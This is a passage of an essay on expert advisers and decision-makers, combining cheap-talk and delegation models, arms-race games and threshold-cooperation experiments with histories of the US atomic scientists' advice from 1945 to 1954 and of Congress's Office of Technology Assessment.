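When b is 0.1, the split comes at 0.3 and the minister chooses either 0.15 or 0.65. At a state of 0.3, the committee wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. It prefers 0.15 in any lower state and 0.65 in any higher one, so it has no reason to lie. This works because "high" is too vague for the committee to exaggerate by a small amount. When the state is 0.2, for example, the committee wants 0.3, but saying "high" would get it 0.65, which is much too strict even for the committee.

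Crawford and Sobel showed that, under standard assumptions, the adviser in every equilibrium in effect reports only which interval the state lies in. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was right.

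With more than two messages, the committee must be indifferent at every boundary, which makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest interval has length L, then N intervals have to add up to 1:

NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

L must be positive, so advice can carry N distinct messages only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. Dean (2017) derives an equivalent limit in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*. When b is 0.1, 2N(N − 1)b is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the committee can say "low" or "high" but cannot add "medium". When b is 0.25 or more, the committee cannot send even two distinct messages, so the minister learns nothing.

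She may also learn nothing from a committee with a small bias. If she expects its messages to be uninformative, she ignores them, and the committee then has no reason to say anything useful. Economists call this a "babbling" equilibrium. It exists however closely the two sides agree, so the formula gives only an upper limit on what advice can achieve.

### Letting the expert decide

An interval of length L adds L³/12 to the minister's expected loss. With b at 0.1 and two messages, her loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, which is less than half her loss without advice. If she lets the committee set the rules, it always chooses t + 0.1, which is 0.1 too strict for her, so her loss is b², or 0.01. Her loss is lower because she accepts a small, constant error instead of guessing where the state lies within a wide interval.

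The comparison comes out the same way for other small biases:

| Adviser's bias (b) | Most messages possible | Loss with advice | Loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.09 |

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) established the general result that a decision-maker does better by delegating to a better-informed agent than by communicating with that agent, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. In the table, delegation does better than advice whenever advice carries any information at all. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme, probably because a committee that fears a veto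 will propose what the minister would accept instead of what the facts support.

This is the strongest formal case for an authoritative body. It carries most weight when the decision-maker knows least, as is often true of a politician facing a new technology. The committee also wouldn't have to take power from anyone, because a minister who understood the model would hand over the decision willingly.

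The weak point is that b stays the same after the committee gets its authority. Laboratories and companies that could afford to ignore an advisory committee have a strong reason to influence who sits on one that sets their rules. Its members may also come to enjoy being in charge. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that authority brings a 10% chance that the committee's bias grows from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected loss from delegation becomes:

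0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.009 + 0.064 = 0.073

That loss is more than twice the 0.031 loss with advice. Advice is the better choice when the chance of such a change is above about 3.3%.

An adviser can be captured too, but the minister's own judgement limits the harm. If the advisory committee faced the same 10% risk and she never noticed the change, the committee, once captured, would say "high" every time and she would keep choosing 0.65. Her expected loss would be about 0.038, still far below the 0.073 under delegation.

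This advantage depends on how much authority the committee has. With a bias of 0.8, the committee often sets rules far above 1, stricter than anything the minister could want. If the law capped the rules at 1, her loss from delegation would also be about 0.038, and she would have no reason to prefer either arrangement. The gap would also shrink if she could take the authority back after a bad year. So the illustration is a much stronger argument against broad authority that is hard to revoke than against authority in general.

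Delegation also has less advantage over asking for advice when the choice is yes or no. A committee that wants a ban will recommend one, and if the minister still does better by following its recommendations than by ignoring them, she will make the same decisions the committee would have made. The gains in the table come from choices with many possible levels, such as how strict a rule should be or how much to spend.

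In Crawford and Sobel's model the adviser already knows the facts, but real experts have to decide what to investigate. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* examines an expert who makes that choice. If he has authority, he finds out what is best for himself and does it. If he can only advise, he knows that the decision-maker will discount advice based on such self-interested research, and this can give him a reason to study what is useful to them both. Advisers may also be more open when research takes effort. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, found that an adviser who has to work for information passes on everything she learns. Both results favour asking for advice over handing over the decision, but neither shows that advice is always better.

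### When two sides have to decide

So far we have considered only one decision-maker, but decisions about dangerous technologies often involve several, and what each should do depends on what it expects the others to do. For example, two countries, A and B, might each choose between starting a programme to engineer dangerous viruses and holding back. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

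| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries like joint restraint best, but a country that restrains alone gets nothing. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will restrain. Restraint is worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so restraint is better when p is above 2/3. If each country thinks the other is equally likely to race or restrain, both will race, even though both would prefer joint restraint.

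A credible public report can change this outcome without changing anyone's payoffs. Suppose inspectors visit both countries and find no sign of a programme, and each government's estimate of p rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Restraint is now worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so both hold back. Publication matters because A needs to know that B has also read the report and become less afraid.

The countries' own promises are less convincing, because even a country that secretly plans to race would promise restraint. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other country holds back. An outside body without this motive can predict restraint more credibly than either government can promise it. Its members might come from neutral states, or it might one day be an AI system that both rivals consult. But such a body could be tempted to sound more confident than it is, since a groundless forecast of restraint would come true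 if both sides believed it.

Now change one number, so that racing alone pays 5:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

In this prisoners' dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Racing is worth 2 + 3p to A, which is more than the 4p it gets from restraining, for every possible p. Even if A learned from a perfectly reliable report that B would restrain, A would still do better by racing, and would collect 5.

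Enforcement can help. If a treaty imposed a penalty of 1.5 on any country that raced, racing alone would be worth 3.5 and a joint race 0.5, so restraint would be better for any p above one half. Evidence can have the same effect if it shows a government that it had its own payoffs wrong. Researchers might find that engineered viruses would probably escape and kill many people in the country that made them, so that racing alone is worth only 3. The payoffs would then match the first table, and the government's choice would again depend on its beliefs about the other side.

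### Known and unknown thresholds

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether knowledge of a danger can replace enforcement. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into 40 groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips for a common pool and could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool earned each member of the group €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost a much larger sum, usually €15, from a separate fund of €20. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding. The instructions did not mention climate change.

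In half of the groups, the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips. If the nine other members each bought 15, the tenth could save €5 by leaving out the expensive chips but would then lose €15, so keeping the promise was clearly better. In the other half, a computerised spinning wheel picked a threshold from 100 to 200 after the students had paid. Within that range, each additional expensive chip cut the risk of the loss by one percentage point. The chip cost €1 and was worth about 20 cents to the buyer, including the usual 5 cents, but €2 to the ten students together, so they were again in a prisoners' dilemma.

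Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether the students knew the size of the loss or only that it would be between €10 and €20. Each combination had ten groups:

| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| Only the size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| Only the threshold | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

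Both failures among the groups with a known threshold happened because one student bought far fewer chips than pledged. Across those groups, 98% of students contributed at least as much as they had pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, students proposed higher targets, but about four in five contributed less than their pledge. They still contributed more than pure self-interest predicts, which is nothing. The most common choice was to buy all ten cheap chips and no expensive ones.

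In an experiment on cooperation to avoid a catastrophe, uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made no significant difference, but uncertainty about where it would begin wrecked cooperation. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* gives the theory behind the experiment, which is that a known threshold enforces an agreement by itself because a country that cheats brings the disaster on itself as well. An information institution could therefore help countries cooperate without any power to punish them, if it could tell them where the danger starts. Scientific panels that advise on environmental treaties often cannot locate that point with much precision, and a panel that pretended to would be manipulating the governments it advised.

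The precision needed may be very high. Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested narrower ranges and found that behaviour changed sharply around a dividing line. No group avoided the loss when the threshold lay between 135 and 165 or between 140 and 160, but four in ten did when it lay between 145 and 155.

In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) repeated the test with a different game. They put 240 people at the University of Western Australia in groups of six and gave each person $40. Over ten rounds, everyone chose how much to pay into a common fund, and if the fund ended below the threshold, they lost 90% of the money they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it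 lay between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of these groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range.

Groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42% for groups that stayed uncertain. Uncertainty therefore reduced the chance of avoiding the loss here too, though much less than in the German experiment. The chance was 38% after a warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds to $84–156, and 61% after one that narrowed it to $108–132. The narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with only ten groups in each condition, the rise from 42% to 61% was not statistically significant.

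Each group that received the warning with the narrower range could have made itself completely safe by paying $132, or $22 a person. Only two of the ten did so. To save $2 a person, most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left an even chance of disaster. The precise information did not make them as careful as an adviser might expect.

Students playing for a few dozen euros or dollars are a rough stand-in for governments, which differ in wealth and in how much a disaster would hurt them. The experiments also gave everybody information that they had no reason to doubt. The committee in Crawford and Sobel's model isn't trusted that much, and with a bias of 0.1 it can credibly say only "low" or "high". Even much narrower ranges failed to help the German students. An adviser who wants to help countries cooperate may therefore need their trust even more than one who advises a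 single minister.

### Reputation, rivals and evidence that people can check

These models and Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment treat each decision as if it happened only once. A committee that advises the same minister every year has more to lose by exaggerating, because if she catches it, she will discount what it says next time. This makes advice more useful than the formula suggests, but the effect is weaker for technologies whose dangers take decades to appear.

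Repeated dealings also change the incentives in the race where a country that races alone gets 5. Suppose each country restrains itself until the other races, and then races in every later round. A country that breaks the agreement gains 1 immediately, by getting 5 instead of 4, but loses 2 in each round that follows. Restraint is then worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is always at least one in three. This requires each country to find out whether the other has raced. Inspectors could tell them, and would need no power to punish anyone. But the threat of retaliation doesn't deter a country from racing if the first to finish gains a decisive advantage, because the loser cannot respond.

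A minister can also consult more than one adviser. Lu (2017) extended Crawford and Sobel's model to several advisers and found that, when they may be slightly wrong about the facts, the decision-maker still cannot learn everything. Consulting people with small, opposing biases does help. The minister might ask the safety-minded biologists and then a group of researchers who find the existing rules a nuisance. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears from a junior official only through a senior one with the opposite bias. For some levels of disagreement, the minister does better with this filtered advice than by delegating, which reverses Dessein's result.

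Evidence the minister can check makes the largest difference. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose the committee can prove how great the danger is by showing the minister its accident records, and she knows it has them. The committee wants strict rules, so it will produce the records if they show great danger. If it says nothing, she can infer that the danger is lower than that. A committee with records of moderate danger will then produce them too, so that she doesn't assume the danger is even smaller. The same reasoning applies to each lower level of danger, until she can take silence to mean that there is no danger at all.

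The minister then learns the state exactly, and her loss falls to zero, below the 0.01 she would lose by handing over the decision. She keeps her authority, and the committee changes her mind only by showing her something true. But this works only if she knows the records exist and has someone she trusts to read them.

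## The atomic scientists who advised the US government, 1945 to 1954

In the spring of 1945, the scientists building the atomic bomb knew more about it than anyone else, but secrecy rules stopped them from discussing it with the public, Congress or most of the government. Their advice could reach President Truman only through a handful of officials. Over the next nine years, some of these scientists advised the government on whether to drop the bomb without warning, how to control atomic energy internationally and whether to build the hydrogen bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, worked on all three questions, and in 1954 the government revoked his security clearance.

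### Two pieces of advice in June 1945

In early May 1945 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, set up the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials, to recommend how to use the atomic bomb. It had a Scientific Panel of four physicists: Oppenheimer, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi. On 31 May Lawrence suggested demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese before using it on a city. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, the others feared that the bomb might fail, or that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area. The next day the committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

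Compton ran the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had already finished much of its work on the bomb. After he told his staff what the committee had concluded, seven of them, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, wrote a reply within two weeks. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years, because foreign physicists knew the basic science and the Soviet Union almost certainly had uranium. It argued that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that distrust was the main obstacle to one. If the United States secretly built such a weapon and then suddenly used it on a city, the report warned, few countries would believe its later offer to give the weapon up.

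Franck and his colleagues proposed to show the bomb first to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could still use it on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved. If no international agreement was possible, they thought even a demonstration might be a mistake, because an arms race would begin as soon as other countries knew that the bomb worked. They therefore advised against a surprise attack whether or not an agreement was possible.

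The Franck Report, written by Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago in June 1945, predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just over four years later. But the scientists underestimated the bomb itself. They thought a bomb as powerful as 20,000 tons of TNT might be ten years away, but the one that destroyed Nagasaki two months later was about that powerful. They also doubted that the first bombs could break Japan's will to fight. They probably underestimated the bomb because the project's secrecy rules limited what they knew about the work at Los Alamos.

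Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so Franck gave it to one of Stimson's assistants, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton attached a note that criticised the report for ignoring the lives the bomb might save. But he also urged Stimson to study it, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

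The Scientific Panel gave its own advice on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The panel reported that scientists disagreed, but it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before it was used and asking them how to cooperate. It added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political and military problems the bomb raised.

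On 21 June the Interim Committee repeated its recommendation to use the bomb at the earliest opportunity. Five days later Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, gave him a summary of the Chicago scientists' arguments. Nobody knows whether Stimson saw the full report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted it, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall". In July Leo Szilard, another of the seven, organised a petition to Truman, who never saw it.

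Access therefore determined which scientists the Interim Committee heard. The panel had a standing invitation to advise, while the Chicago group depended on assistants and on Compton, a panel member who disagreed with them. But better access might not have changed the outcome. Ralph Bard, the undersecretary of the navy, was a member of the committee, and his 27 June request for a preliminary warning to Japan also failed. The historian Barton Bernstein argues that Truman and his advisers considered the bomb a legitimate weapon and saw no reason to explore alternatives.

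If Bernstein is right, the panel did not change the decision either. It endorsed what the committee had recommended two weeks earlier, so it does not meet Dahl's condition that the decision-makers would probably have acted differently otherwise. The panel had less success when it asked for more than the committee had already recommended. The committee did recommend telling Stalin about the bomb, but in July Truman mentioned to him only a new weapon of unusual destructive force and said nothing about cooperation.

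The Chicago scientists then turned to the public. Rabinowitch helped start the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which published a censored version of the report in May 1946. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how censors had already altered the original. The scientists had written that the bomb was a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb, and somebody had changed "million" to "thousand".

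### The proposed Atomic Development Authority

In January 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants to study the international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group. Oppenheimer was its only nuclear physicist, and the other three were company executives. According to *The Manhattan Project*, Oppenheimer did most to shape the result. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote that they had at first expected only to list the options. After a month of study, they agreed on the essentials of a plan.

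The consultants started with the idea that countries would promise not to build bombs and let inspectors check, but they unanimously rejected it. Much of the work needed for atomic power was also needed for bombs, so inspectors would often have to judge what a plant's owners intended. One kind of uranium plant alone might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want such a dreary job, and inspectors who did no research would fall behind the people trying to deceive them. Each country would also fear that the others were cheating, which would give it a reason to start a secret programme.

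Their alternative was an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and hold the stockpiles. It would build and operate every plant that could make material for bombs. It would also do research on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to know of any new way to make a bomb. It would license countries and companies to run research reactors and, later, some power plants, and would lease them "denatured" fuel, which it had treated to make it hard to use in a bomb.

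Under this plan, any uranium mine run by a country would be a violation, whatever the country wanted the uranium for. The consultants had avoided the difficulty of verifying motives, because inspectors would only need to find out whether a forbidden mine or plant existed. Inspection would still matter, but the Authority's own geologists and engineers could do much of it in the course of their work.

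The Authority would not have had an army strong enough to protect its plants, so *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed spreading them among many countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, others would still have similar plants on theirs. The seizure would be an obvious warning, and the consultants estimated that the country would need at least a year to make enough bombs to influence a war.

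The proposed body would have controlled a whole industry, and the consultants who designed it knew that other people would worry about its power. They wanted a part of the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council, to oversee it roughly as Congress oversees American agencies, and they wanted to leave every safe activity to countries and companies. But outsiders could not fully check the consultants' reasoning, because security rules prevented some of the facts from being published. A group of experts later had to issue a statement because the public had misunderstood how much safety denaturing could provide.

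### Why the Soviet Union refused

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the consultants could not stop him from changing it. On 14 June 1946, he told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as *The Baruch Plan* (1946) records. He kept the proposed Authority but added automatic punishment for violations, which went much further than the consultants had, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

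Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto a punishment. The Soviet Union was usually outnumbered in the UN Security Council, so its main protection there was the power to veto action, which each of the five permanent members held. Time's *International: Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates applauded Baruch's speech but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. In *312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, quoted Baruch's terms, under which the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls and punishments were in place. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in a telegram that Gromyko wanted a ban on atomic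 weapons and the destruction of existing stocks. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs before it could check whether anyone else was building them. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories before the United States gave up anything comparable. Soviet diplomats also complained that the Authority would be an American-dominated trust, since Washington could count on a majority of votes.

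On 30 December the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report that included the American plan. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called it a "historic agreement". But the report had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. According to the Department of Energy's *International Control*, the plan had effectively failed by early 1947.

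Some historians doubt that the Soviet Union would have accepted any version of the plan. Stalin already had a crash programme to build a bomb. The Soviet documents in *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The consultants' original plan would also have put foreign geologists on Soviet soil, and it did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority began work.

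This view seems more likely than not, though nobody can test it because the United States never offered the milder plan. Baruch's terms gave Stalin an easy reason to refuse, but Stalin probably had stronger reasons of his own. As in the simple model of an arms race, a treaty with penalties can make holding back worthwhile for two rivals. But they have to create the treaty while they are still racing, before it protects either of them.

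### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

In 1946 Congress put American atomic energy under a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave it a General Advisory Committee of nine outside experts appointed by the president. The committee had no authority, but most of the first commissioners were not scientists and relied heavily on it. Oppenheimer chaired the committee from 1947 to 1952.

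After the Soviet test of August 1949, several people urged the government to build a hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light ones and has almost no upper limit on its power. Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, had wanted to build one since the war. Lawrence and his colleague Luis Alvarez went to Washington to lobby officials and members of Congress. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, wrote to the others that the country needed an effort comparable to the one that produced the first atomic bomb. He suggested asking the advisory committee how to proceed quickly.

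The committee met from 28 to 30 October and considered whether to proceed at all. All eight members present opposed a crash programme. They thought an energetic effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. But the design they knew of would probably need a lot of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and the reactors that made tritium could otherwise make plutonium for atomic bombs. They also saw no military need for a weapon so large that it could hardly be used on anything except a city. They did recommend making more material for atomic bombs and developing smaller bombs for the battlefield.

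They gave their moral and political reasons in two annexes. Oppenheimer signed the longer one with James Conant, Lee DuBridge, Hartley Rowe, Cyril Smith and Oliver Buckley. These six thought the hydrogen bomb might become a weapon of genocide and that the United States should never build it. By refusing, they argued, the country could set an example and limit how destructive wars became. In the other annex, Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the bomb "an evil thing considered in any light", but they tied American restraint to inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. If a country broke the pledge by testing one, others could probably detect the test.

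The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden. He had signed the Franck Report four years earlier, but this time he had written to Oppenheimer that although he deplored the prospect of such a programme, he could not conclude that the country should avoid it.

Access to the president was much less of a problem than it had been in 1945. The AEC voted three to two against the crash programme, and Truman received its views. He also asked Acheson, Lilienthal and the secretary of defence to advise him. But supporters of the programme had good access too. Strauss wrote to Truman directly, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that it would be intolerable for only the Soviet Union to have the weapon. The public learned of the secret debate in November, when a senator mentioned it on television.

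On 31 January 1950 the three advisers met Truman for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. When the advisers said yes, he decided to go ahead with the American one. In March he approved a more urgent programme.

The disagreement was largely about what would happen if the United States held back alone. The six signers of the longer annex thought the danger was tolerable because the country could answer a hydrogen bomb with its many atomic bombs. The Joint Chiefs disagreed. Acheson, by then secretary of state, told an aide that he could not see how to persuade a hostile opponent to disarm by example. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. This counts against setting an example, but it counts less against Fermi and Rabi's pledge, which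 Truman never tried, because Washington would at least have learned more about Soviet intentions from it.

The committee did get the additional bomb material and battlefield weapons it wanted, but other officials wanted them too. It lost the argument over the hydrogen bomb completely. It was right that the 1949 design had serious technical problems, but Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam overcame them with a new idea in 1951. Oppenheimer accepted that the new design would work and stopped opposing the programme on technical grounds. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952.

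### Oppenheimer's security hearing

In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information, and in December the AEC, which Strauss now led, sent him a list of charges. Most were about his links with communists in the 1930s and 1940s. Others were about a false story he had told security officers in 1943 about a friend who had approached him on behalf of the Soviet Union. The last charge was that he had advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949, had kept opposing it after Truman's decision, and had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

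A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. The AEC's lawyer questioned Oppenheimer at length about the 1949 report and suggested that his moral objections had come late, since he had helped choose the targets for the atomic bomb. Teller testified that he thought Oppenheimer was loyal, but would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better and trusted more. Rabi pointed out that Oppenheimer was a consultant, and said, "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period."

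The board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. The majority found him loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets, but considered his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing" to raise doubts about his future role. They thought the project would have gone faster if he had supported it enthusiastically. On 29 June, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire, the AEC upheld the decision by four votes to one. The commissioners in the majority based their decision on his character and associations, and denied that his opinions about the hydrogen bomb had counted against him.

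On 16 December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the secretary of energy, vacated the AEC's decision to revoke Oppenheimer's clearance because the AEC had broken its own rules. For example, Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see some of the evidence the board had read. Granholm did not reconsider whether he should have kept his clearance, but she concluded that the AEC's leaders seemed to have been more interested in discrediting him in debates over nuclear weapons than in protecting secrets.

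### Too little power or too much

The scientists' advice may have failed because they lacked power. The government ignored the Franck Report, let Baruch change the plan for international control, and rejected their 1949 advice against developing the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer had no veto, so Truman could overrule him in a seven-minute meeting. Officials later ended Oppenheimer's career as an adviser by taking away his security clearance.

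Strauss could have let Oppenheimer's AEC contract run out without a hearing, as Rabi suggested, but that would not have ended Oppenheimer's influence. He was one of the most famous scientists in the country, and he also advised other parts of the government. Some Air Force leaders resented his support for air defence and battlefield weapons, which they saw as competition for their long-range bombers. And if young physicists stayed away from a project because he disliked it, he could slow it down even after a president had approved it.

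By the definitions used here, that would have been a small amount of power, because Oppenheimer could have helped obstruct something that an informed president wanted. There is little evidence that he did so. Los Alamos worked on the hydrogen bomb throughout, and its main difficulty until 1951 was the lack of a workable design. Oppenheimer had only influence over the decision itself, since Truman could hear Teller's side and reject Oppenheimer's advice. His opponents reacted to what he might be able to do, as Ngo would expect of people who cannot verify someone's motives. Secrecy made this worse, because Oppenheimer could not show the public what he had advised, so few people could judge whether he deserved the suspicion.

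The scientists lost the decisions because they lacked authority, but because of Oppenheimer's reputation, losing did not protect him. An adviser who asks for no formal power can still provoke resistance if people think that others will follow him.

The committee continued its work after Oppenheimer lost his security clearance. In July 1954, two weeks after the AEC voted against him, it met in New Mexico with Rabi as chairman and heard from the weapons laboratories. The AEC had opened one of them, Livermore in California, in 1952, after Teller and Lawrence campaigned for it and the committee advised against it. Livermore gave the government a second group of weapons designers who could check what Los Alamos told it, though both laboratories had an interest in building more bombs.

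## Two advisers to the US Congress: the Office of Technology Assessment and the Congressional Budget Office

The atomic scientists advised presidents and their officials, but members of Congress had few experts of their own. When they voted on a missile defence or a supersonic airliner, much of their technical advice came from the agencies that wanted the money. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study new technologies, and in 1974 it created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to estimate what laws would cost. Both offices served Congress and had similar policies of not telling it what to do. In 1995 Congress closed OTA and kept CBO, although CBO had angered presidents of both parties.

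### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

The idea for OTA came from Emilio Daddario, a Democratic congressman who wanted Congress to anticipate the harm that technologies might do. Critics called it "technology harassment", and some members of Congress worried that the office would take over their decisions. When one member objected to a document that called OTA's board a "policymaking body", the congressman in charge of the bill promised that OTA would have no policymaking powers over Congress. Kunkle (1995) concluded in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* that the bill passed mainly because members wanted technical advice that didn't come from the executive branch.

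A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed OTA. Committee chairs requested most of the studies. These requests needed the agreement of the committee's senior minority-party member and then the board's approval. According to *Science and Congress* (Keiper, 2005), a typical study took 18 to 24 months and cost about half a million dollars. A small staff team wrote it with advice from a panel whose members disagreed with one another. The panel for a 1993 study of the drug industry, for example, included company officials, activists and economists. The report described several policies and their likely consequences, and left the choice to Congress.

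OTA produced more than 700 publications in just over two decades, on subjects from nuclear proliferation to hip fractures. Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, put OTA's annual budget at $22 million and its staff at fewer than 200.

In 1983 a committee asked OTA whether polygraphs worked. The staff reviewed published experiments and found that polygraphs detected lies better than chance in criminal investigations, though with considerable error, and that there was no scientific support for using them to screen personnel. In 1988 Congress strictly limited employers' use of polygraphs, and Keiper thinks OTA's findings were a large part of the reason. Other influences may have mattered during those five years, so nobody can be sure that Congress would have acted differently without the study. But if the study did help, it did so by persuasion, because members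 who doubted it could look at the same experiments or ignore it.

OTA also reviewed a plan by the Social Security Administration to buy more than $1 billion of computers and network equipment. It considered the purchase sound but believed the agency hadn't thought enough about how to use the equipment. Congress then chose from the options OTA had offered. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican on OTA's board, later said the study had saved $368 million, enough to pay for OTA for more than 16 years.

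### Neutrality as a way to survive

The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* that whether experts who work closely with politicians take sides depends on how their institution is built. An adviser with one boss, such as a president's science adviser, does well by helping that boss win arguments. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) answered to both parties in both chambers, and if it sided with some members, others could turn against it. Its staff therefore had a good reason to keep their political preferences out of their reports. In Bimber's account, OTA was neutral because neutrality helped it survive, and its staff didn't need to be unusually impartial.

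OTA's early history supports this. At first, board members placed their own aides on the staff. In 1977 a Republican left the board, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy had turned it into a "one-man operation". Russell Peterson, the next director, took control of hiring. When a senator threatened to halve OTA's budget, Peterson replied that he would rather have half the budget and be credible.

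But Peterson also drew up his own list of subjects for OTA to study, using suggestions from more than 5,000 outsiders. Committee chairs feared that these studies would displace the ones they wanted, and Senator Orrin Hatch objected to a study of population growth. Peterson resigned in 1979, after less than a year and a half. His successor, the physicist John Gibbons, made OTA serve the committees again, and its reputation improved in both parties. Serving the committees kept OTA from controlling which questions Congress could ask, but it also made it harder for OTA to warn Congress about a danger that no committee had noticed.

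A neutral office can still reach conclusions that hurt one party. In 1984 OTA published a paper on President Reagan's plan for a defence against Soviet missiles. The physicist Ash Carter wrote it under contract, without OTA's usual panels. He thought such a defence was too unlikely to work to be a basis for national policy. A much longer OTA report in 1988 concluded that the defence could destroy at best "a modest fraction" of the incoming missiles. Democrats used the report to argue for scaling back the programme, and many Republicans resented OTA for it.

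### Why Congress closed the office

Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending, and OTA closed at the end of September 1995. Its supporters nearly moved its work to the Library of Congress's Congressional Research Service (CRS), but the Librarian of Congress opposed the move.

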